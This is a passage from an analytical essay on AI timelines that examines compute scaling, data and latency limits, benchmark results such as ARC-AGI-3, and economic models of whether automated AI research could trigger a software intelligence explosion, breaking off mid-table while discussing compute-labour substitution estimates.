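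The companies can no longer easily fund this growth from their own business. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of those four and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to run down savings, borrow or sell shares, so the pace of scaling depends more on what lenders and investors believe. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That shows investors and customers were still willing to pay in 2026, though not that they will accept several more increases of the same proportion.

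**Data.** Data needs grow only with the square root of compute, so a run with ten thousand times GPT-4's compute needs about a hundred times its data. At the low end of Epoch AI's data estimate, 400 trillion tokens allow a run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same scaling, the 2030 run would need about 730 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and images, video and audio could perhaps triple the total. Enough data probably exists, although much of the web is low quality and a model learns less from text it has already seen.

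Data on particular skills may be a harder problem. In an older framework, Epoch AI argued that general data would not constrain progress, but that automation could stall on a few essential tasks for which good examples are scarce. Its main example is robotics, because skills learned in simulation may transfer badly to real machines. Even unlimited web text would not show how an experienced manager decides what to leave undone.

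**Communication delay.** In each training step, the model processes a batch of data layer by layer, then passes corrections back through the same layers. Each step must wait for the last one to finish, and signals between chips take time. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra data improves the model little. Larger models then need more steps, each of which takes longer, until training takes too many months to be practical. Epoch AI put this "latency wall" at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or above. It hardly matters for training runs in 2030, but would matter for another thousandfold increase by 2035.

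None of these limits rules out the 2030 run. In a later study, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again found that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until then. It named changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

AI developers may choose not to carry out a training run even if it is feasible. Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that, on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in 2025 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier.

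GPT-4.5's benchmark scores don't support the conclusion some people drew from this, that scaling had stopped working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, which left little time for methods to change. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute and scored at least as well as that estimate predicts. The estimate relies on benchmarks and one family of models, so it can't show that the gain was worth the price.

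OpenAI seems to have decided that it was not. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed the company considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to a focus on post-training, the stages after pre-training that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Extra compute was improving OpenAI's models more in post-training, but the company hadn't yet worked out how to use very large amounts of it there. Epoch AI expected that once it had, OpenAI would train its next flagship, GPT-6, with more compute than GPT-4.5.

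Extrapolating only from the final training runs of OpenAI's best-known models is misleading. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

The episode still weakens the claim that compute is the main driver, because OpenAI used better methods to get a better model from a smaller run. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a more extreme case. DeepSeek reportedly trained it with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet it is among the models that outscore PhD-level experts on science questions where GPT-4 did little better than random guessing (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

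Defenders of compute reply that better methods may themselves come from more compute. Epoch AI pointed out that algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in fields as different as chess engines and logic solvers. This makes sense if many ideas only work at scale, or if researchers find them by running many experiments, but it would be a strange coincidence if algorithms came purely from clever ideas. Epoch AI held this view only tentatively. If it is right, a slowdown in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, so a compute-led scenario would depend even more on the supply of compute.

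### A second route, or a gain that comes once?

The extra compute in post-training goes mainly into reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts it towards whatever worked. Models that learn this way can use long chains of reasoning, so they also benefit from more compute when they run. Together, these methods can turn more compute into capability without a larger pre-trained model.

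Run-time compute can replace training compute to some extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment with a simple board game in which each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the run-time compute needed by a factor of about fifteen. They also cite an estimate that several known techniques can each cut training compute about tenfold if the developer uses somewhat more than ten times as much compute at run time. This makes longer reasoning valuable, but each technique can provide its tenfold saving only once.

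Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Suppose its share of a developer's training compute rises from 1% to 50% in two years, while the total grows fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth falls to about fourfold a year. The model keeps the ability it has gained, but the unusually fast progress ends.

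*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, estimates that METR's time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months before. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equal to roughly two extra years of progress at the old pace. On this account, compute-led timelines shorten by only about two years.

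Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, also expects progress to slow from 2027, but puts more weight on run-time compute. *METR Time Horizons* reports his view that longer reasoning has been the main driver of recent gains, so progress should soon return to its pre-2024 rate. The cost structure supports this view, because a developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Going from one minute of reasoning to a hundred may be affordable, but going from a hundred to ten thousand multiplies the cost of every task by another hundred.

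The falling price of reasoning weakens Ord's argument. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at tenfold a year, a hundred times as much reasoning would cost in two years what the original amount costs now. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Ord could be right that longer reasoning brought a burst of progress but wrong that the burst has to end in 2027. And if returns to larger pre-trained models have held up, as the Llama comparison suggests, developers can go back to building them once reinforcement learning becomes as expensive as pre-training.

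### Can language models deal with the unfamiliar?

More compute is of little use if it goes into the wrong kind of system. In 2025 many sceptics believed that language models recombine what they have seen and can't generalise to new problems, and they cited low scores on the ARC puzzles. That evidence has largely disappeared. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, the original set.

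In March 2026 the foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. The foundation verified these scores on environments it doesn't publish.

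Astra's September score depended heavily on the harness, the software through which a model sees the test environment and acts in it. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard figure is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one is arguably better evidence of what the current approach can do, since users are free to run a model with better software. The foundation did not claim that Astra is AGI.

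These results count against the sceptics, but they are also hard to explain by growth in compute alone. Training compute that grows fivefold a year only slightly more than doubles in six months. The best standard score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, and changing the harness added another 37 points to the same model's score. Most of the improvement probably came from better training methods, practice on similar tasks and longer reasoning.

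Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years the head of AI research at Meta, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this because, unlike most work, its environments are small, respond at once and make clear when the player has succeeded. The much shorter time horizons that METR found for visual computer use fit LeCun's view that models trained mostly on text are weak elsewhere. But TAI doesn't require human-level ability at everything, so a compute-led scenario could still happen even if he is right about human intelligence.

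### TAI by about 2030, or slower progress

If compute and algorithms drive AI progress, it should be fastest while both are growing fastest, but neither can keep growing at its present rate for long. If the four big technology companies kept increasing their capital spending by 77% a year, it would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to about $7 trillion in 2030. Research staff can't grow indefinitely either, and each improvement in algorithms tends to take more work than the last. So either TAI arrives during the rapid growth, by about 2030, or progress slows and TAI may take much longer. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people inside AI companies have held such two-peaked timelines, but calls this picture a little overstated.

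Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold until the end of 2030, and growth in both then slows to 50% a year. Effective compute would rise about 20,000-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, but less than 60-fold over the next five years. Someone who knew only that TAI would arrive somewhere in this range of effective compute, and considered each tenfold increase equally likely to produce it, would put about 70% probability on TAI before 2031.

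That calculation assumes that the compute needed for TAI lies within the range, which may be false. Convergence Analysis stresses that nobody can give a meaningful upper bound on it. Comparisons with the brain have not helped much. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a human needs the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP to learn everything up to adulthood. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much and did not transform society. Its training was therefore far less efficient than human learning, but we can't tell from this how much more compute would make up for the inefficiency.

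The 2030 date is also uncertain. Growth may fade over several years as one input after another becomes expensive. Rising AI revenue could pay for more chips, and automated research could take over from human staff, but then the scenario would no longer depend on compute alone. Without either of those, the argument seems right. Someone who believes in Straight Path and sees no TAI by 2031 should not simply push the date back five years, because each of those years would bring much less new compute than the years before.

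### How much research scaling alone would add

AI could change society by doing science, even if it didn't speed up AI development itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much scaling could contribute to research in general. They measure "AI research effort" by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. In their moderate scenario, no software feedback loop starts. Over a decade, training compute rises 10,000-fold before it meets limits such as power, and the compute available for running models rises by the same factor. Algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient, which keeps the past ratio of efficiency gains to growth in training compute.

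Multiplying these gives a hundred-billionfold (10¹¹) increase in research effort, or about 12-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by around 4% a year. Once AI did as much research as people do, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has. In the paper's model of technological progress, a 600-fold increase over ten years is enough to produce a century of progress in that time.

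The most doubtful step is the one from training to running. The calculation assumes that each doubling of effective training compute doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. But one of the paper's footnotes derives a less favourable rate, at which effective training compute must quadruple to halve the compute needed to run a model. At that rate, the ten-million-fold gain in training lets the same chips run only about 3,000 times as many AI researchers, and research effort rises about 30-million-fold in the decade, not a hundred-billionfold.

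The lower figure is still far above 600, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the error. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add that developers can use the training gains to make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which may be worth more. The larger doubt is whether a lack of thinking is what holds science back, since more thinking doesn't shorten drug trials, and laboratories need equipment and people to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect fields such as mathematics and computational biology to speed up much more than particle physics. Their growth rates also don't measure the starting point. A 12-fold yearly increase matters little while AI systems can't do most of a researcher's job, and running them on more chips doesn't change that.

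## When would AI that does AI research keep speeding itself up?

Automated AI research speeds itself up only if better software adds to research faster than new improvements become harder to find. Economists have a fairly simple condition for which effect wins. The best current estimates put automated AI research below the level at which it would keep accelerating on its own, but a plausible change to a single input can reverse that conclusion.

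### More research against harder ideas

The condition comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, R research effort, and Ȧ ("A-dot") the rate at which A rises. A common form of the model is:

Ȧ = θ × R^λ × A^φ

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and θ (theta) only sets the scale. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it produces them only about 1.4 times as fast, because people interfere with each other's work or make the same discovery twice. φ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this form for AI companies, with R made up of both researchers and compute. How easily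 one can replace the other is a separate dispute.

Developers care about the percentage by which A rises, which is Ȧ divided by A. If φ is 1, a research staff of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks over time, and keeping it steady takes ever more research. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find values below 1.

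The returns to research combine the two exponents:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, r is 2, so efficiency doubles twice when cumulative research effort doubles once. We can estimate r without knowing λ or φ. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and there are some historical data on both.

### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

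Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stops growing. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that they lose nothing by working in parallel. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, with twice as many researchers to do it. If the first doubling takes 6 months, r decides the rest:

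| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |

When r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings, including the first, fit into about 20 months. This is a software intelligence explosion. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

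Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the top one. So a sceptic has to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last, not just that AI research is getting harder.

Losses from parallel work make an explosion slower, but they don't change whether a laboratory's progress keeps speeding up, as long as r already includes them. If r is 2 and λ is 0.5, the first four doublings take 6, 5.0, 4.2 and 3.6 months, and the whole series takes about 38 months.

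*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that r could well be above 1. An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence, but Forethought suggests that people might keep r near 1 by adding restrictions whenever progress felt too fast and lifting them whenever it felt too slow, as many governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

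The three cases correspond only loosely to Qureshi's scenarios. An r above 1 gives the strong loop of New Engine, and an r of 1 or less looks like the moderate loop of New Spark. But New Spark also requires progress to continue at its old pace after the number of chips stops growing. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months. Software that doubles every 6 months would not match that pace, so automated research would need to improve software faster than human researchers do today just to make up for the lost growth in chips.

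Forethought expects such a jump at the start. It estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every 6 months as of early 2025, and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In 2025 the chips that trained a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years.

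The jump could be much smaller if the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought accepts this possibility but expects better efficiency to reduce the computation they need soon afterwards.

Training time could also slow the loop, since a laboratory can't finish a doubling every two weeks if it has to train each new model for three months. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around the model, don't need a new training run. Developers can also use part of each gain to shorten training. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still give the new model ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore thinks training time would delay an explosion but not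 prevent it.

### How large could an explosion be?

No software can improve forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. The size of an explosion depends on how much room for improvement is left when it begins. If r stays at 2 for ten doublings and progress then stops, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in 20 months. The same gain in effective compute would have taken three years at the old pace. That would be a serious acceleration, but a government could easily mistake it for a good run of ordinary progress. If there is room for twenty doublings, efficiency rises a millionfold in the same 20 months, which is equivalent to six years of progress at the old pace.

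Forethought sees no good reason to expect the ceiling on AI capabilities to be just above the first automated researchers. Humans were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and probably aren't the most intelligent beings that could exist. The first automated researchers will also probably learn far less efficiently than people do, as GPT-4 did, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

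If this argument is right, a software explosion is more likely if automation comes early. If r falls as software approaches its limits, r is more likely to still be above 1 when a laboratory automates its research in 2029 than when one does so in 2045. Someone who moves their expected date for automated research earlier should therefore also expect faster progress afterward.

### When AI only supplies part of the effort

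In the fixed-chip example, research effort rises exactly in step with efficiency. In a real laboratory it may rise more slowly, because people still do some of the work, or faster, because a more capable model can be worth more than extra copies of an old one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put AI capability, C, between the two. Better algorithms make models more capable on the same training compute, and more capable models help find further improvements. The total effect of efficiency on its own improvement has to exceed one:

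ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Each ε (epsilon) is an elasticity, with the output first and the input second. ε(Ȧ,A) is the percentage by which improvement speeds up when efficiency is 1% higher and capability is unchanged. It is the strength of the direct loop and means the same as φ. ε(C,A) is the percentage by which 1% more efficiency raises capability, and ε(Ȧ,C) is the percentage by which 1% more capability speeds up improvement. Their product is the strength of the loop that runs through AI.

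Elasticities along a loop multiply because each step passes on the effect of the step before. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.3%. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.6. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.2, the total is 0.8. Efficiency is now 1% higher but improves only 0.8% faster, so its percentage growth rate falls. If each 1% gain in capability instead speeds up improvement by 0.5%, the total is 1.2 and the percentage growth rate rises. Loops that run through money and chips would add further terms to this total.

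To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of research effort, R. They then subtract the direct loop from both sides and divide by what remains, which is 1 − ε(Ȧ,A). This is valid as long as the direct loop is below one. The result is:

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

ε(R,C) is the percentage by which 1% more capability raises research effort. In the fixed-chip example, the last two terms multiply to exactly one, so the condition reduces to r > 1. Forethought's test is thus a special case of the more general one. A laboratory could have an r of 2 and still fail the general test, if more capable models added little to its research.

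### How high are the returns to research?

Most published estimates of r compare how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought collects the following figures, most of them from analyses by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
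| Reinforcement learning, in use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives the image recognition figure the most weight because that field is closest to frontier AI. It adds that an unpublished preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. The figure for algorithms in general, about 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing 28%, the yearly efficiency gain for the median class of algorithm on large problems, by about 7%, the yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their numbers are a poor guide to how much research took place.

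Two adjustments raise the estimates. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from other improvements, such as making a finished model run faster, and this could raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities could plausibly add another factor of two, because efficiency studies only measure how little compute a model needs to do what older models could already do. Forethought's best guess is therefore that r is about 1 to 4 when compute is growing as it has in the past.

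Forethought lowers the range for r to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips is fixed. In the past, researchers got more compute every year, which let them run more experiments and pick easy improvements at each new scale. Automated researchers without new chips would have neither advantage, although cheaper and better-designed experiments might partly compensate. The main question about bottlenecks is how much such experiments could compensate, and it cannot be answered using any estimate of r from a period of rapid chip growth.

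The remaining range includes both a rapid explosion and a loop that fades at once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes experts as divided in the same way. Some expect several years of progress in a single year, and others expect something to block the loop. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" if chips are held constant and nobody intervenes, but gives no numerical probability. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, a related question that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good prediction record, gave 8%.

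Research effort is hard to measure even in a single field. One could count published papers on language processing, but language models also depend on ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network and owe a great deal to work on computer vision. The estimates of r are too high if the uncounted research grew faster than the counted research, and too low if it grew more slowly.

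The historical figures also describe research by humans. Using them for automated research assumes that an extra AI researcher helps in the same way as an extra human did, and that a million copies of one model would have as many different ideas as a million people. The second assumption seems doubtful, since systems with the same training may all overlook the same thing.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much AI would have to help for the general condition to hold. They start with two of its three terms. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year, so they set r to 1. They measure capability with the ECI, on which training a model with 2.7 times the compute raises its score by about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

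The remaining unknown is how much capability raises research effort. The condition holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would double research effort, and the loop would keep pace with the growing difficulty of research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

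Their estimate of the actual effect is a productivity gain of about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from around that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model, its engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

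This calculation is very rough because it combines the engineers' view of one model with the ECI score of another, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People who feel four times as fast at writing code may spend the time they save checking it. Even a real fourfold gain on engineering tasks would raise research output less than fourfold, because experiments also need compute. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of only 2 to 4% per point.

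The 9% could also understate the loop's current strength, because it is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made engineers 1.4 times as productive, and the other 8 raised that to four times. The later points would then be worth about 13% each, almost enough to reach the threshold.

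The threshold itself is no firmer. The estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and changing that one input moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the published calibration) | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
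| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to 7%, and a real effect of 9% would mean that the acceleration is already sustaining itself. The last row shows the opposite risk, that research effort is growing faster than threefold and each improvement therefore takes more work than the calibration assumes. This may be happening, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

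A separate calculation with figures from the same paper also suggests that the loop is weak for now. A gain of one ECI point appears to help as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on a laboratory's total research effort depends on how much its research relies on AI researchers, which economists would measure by their share of research spending. If one point is equivalent to 30% more AI researchers, that share would have to be about half before one point could raise total effort by 15%. If it is equivalent to only 15% more, even a share of 100% would not quite be enough. No laboratory publishes this share, and the 15 to 30% estimate comes partly from a 2023 study of much older models, so I would treat the calculation as a consistency check.

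The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues, concluding in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The published calibration implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong with Anthropic's fourfold figure, and about 4 to 7 times as strong with METR's survey figures. Much of the disagreement about how close an explosion is could therefore stem from differences in how much people believe engineers who say that AI makes them faster.

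### An acceleration that stays in one place

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which a laboratory would meet the condition for a while and then fail it because AI had improved only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training only 1.8 times as efficient, and making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of training.

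Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that AI agents can find gains more easily in prompting than in pre-training. Agents can try thousands of prompts cheaply and see at once which works best, but finding out whether a pre-training idea works at scale takes a long and expensive run. They call this sketch very heuristic, but it fits a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, then made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are better evidence that returns can fall quickly than of the point at which they do.

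The acceleration could also be confined to abilities that matter for AI research. The loop needs models that are good at improving algorithms, but they don't have to get better at medicine or management. To find out whether broader abilities also accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues add a term for how the benefit of better algorithms changes over time. If the loops add up to 1.2, but the effect of efficiency on broad abilities weakens by 0.3% for every 1% that efficiency rises, the total for broad abilities is 0.9, so AI research would speed up while progress in broad abilities slowed down.

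Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration of this kind to come before a broad one, and it might not produce TAI. But they allow that a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### A weak loop can still be enough

A loop that fails the condition still amplifies growth in the other inputs. Under the published calibration, an effect of 9% per point gives the loop a strength of 0.56. If a laboratory's other research inputs grow by 1%, the loop eventually adds another 0.56%, which adds 0.32%, and so on, to a total of about 2.3%. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mostly through AI help. That estimate is therefore compatible with a loop still below the threshold.

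Even with no growth in chips or human staff, a fading loop can be enough if little further progress is needed. Suppose a laboratory fully automates its research at the start of 2030, which leaves six years until the end of 2035. The table shows the gain in efficiency over those six years, under the same assumptions as the fixed-chip example. It also converts each gain into years of progress at the old pace, when effective compute grew tenfold a year.

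| r | First doubling takes 6 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13-fold (1.1 years) | 73-fold (1.9 years) |
| 0.7 | 46-fold (1.7 years) | 2,000-fold (3.3 years) |
| 1 | 4,000-fold (3.6 years) | 5 × 10²¹-fold (22 years) |

Progress would almost certainly hit physical limits before reaching the bottom right entry. The other entries show that the starting speed can matter as much as r. A loop with an r of 0.7 and a fast start makes nearly as much progress in six years as one with an r of 1 and a slow start, and makes half of it in the first year. Forethought makes a similar point about a pause on new chips. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software alone would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, roughly as fast as AI was improving from all sources in 2025.

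Whether TAI arrives in time then depends on how far away it is. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, a laboratory three years from TAI at the old pace would get there in about four and a half years, or by the middle of 2034. If it were five years away at the old pace, the same loop would take 33 years.

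## Could a shortage of compute, data or human judgement hold automated research back?

Reasoning alone can't show whether a new training method works, so laboratories run experiments, which require chips. This need for chips is the main objection to the scenarios in which automated research leads. In New Spark and New Engine, compute scaling has stalled. If a shortage of chips caused the stall, a thousand times as many automated researchers would still have to share the same chips.

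Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

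The other 90% at OpenAI includes generating training data and training models that it never released, as well as experiments. Epoch AI also relied on figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five for final runs to make up half of the total.

High spending on experiments shows that laboratories value them, but not that progress would stop without more of them. With almost unlimited researchers, a laboratory might need fewer experiments for each discovery.

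### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be research compute, L research labour (human or AI), and F the research effort they produce together:

F = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) / σ

γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the cheapest mix will use about σ% more compute per researcher. "Constant" means that σ is the same for every mix of the two.

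Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. Automation then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, s is −1 and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 2, s is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table extends the example to other values. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
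|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, but the limit can be quite high. At σ = 0.8, automated researchers could still raise effort up to sixteenfold, so evidence that compute is a bottleneck is not enough to show that the limit is low.

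At the lowest ceiling, a laboratory would speed up once and then slow down. Suppose automation doubles the laboratory's research effort, which then stays constant. If r is 1 and the next doubling of efficiency would have taken 6 months, it now takes 3, and the next three take 6, 12 and 24 months. Efficiency rises eightfold in the first 21 months. An eightfold gain in effective compute took less than a year when chips and algorithms were both improving.

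*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, derives what σ means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, fixed compute doesn't prevent one, and the outcome depends on r. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ, the effect of past progress on new progress, to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a human research staff of constant size could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

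### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

Their method relies on relative prices. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies' responses show how easily they could swap one for the other. If labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute, a company with a σ of 0.5 will use about 3 times as much compute per researcher, and one with a σ of 2 will use 100 times as much. The method only works if companies choose the cheapest mix and if AI did almost no research before 2025.

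The first version uses the amount of research compute as the input. Companies used far more compute per researcher as it became cheaper, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, automated researchers could easily make up for a fixed supply of chips.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, although chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

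The gap between the two versions remains when Whitfill and Wu change the data:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
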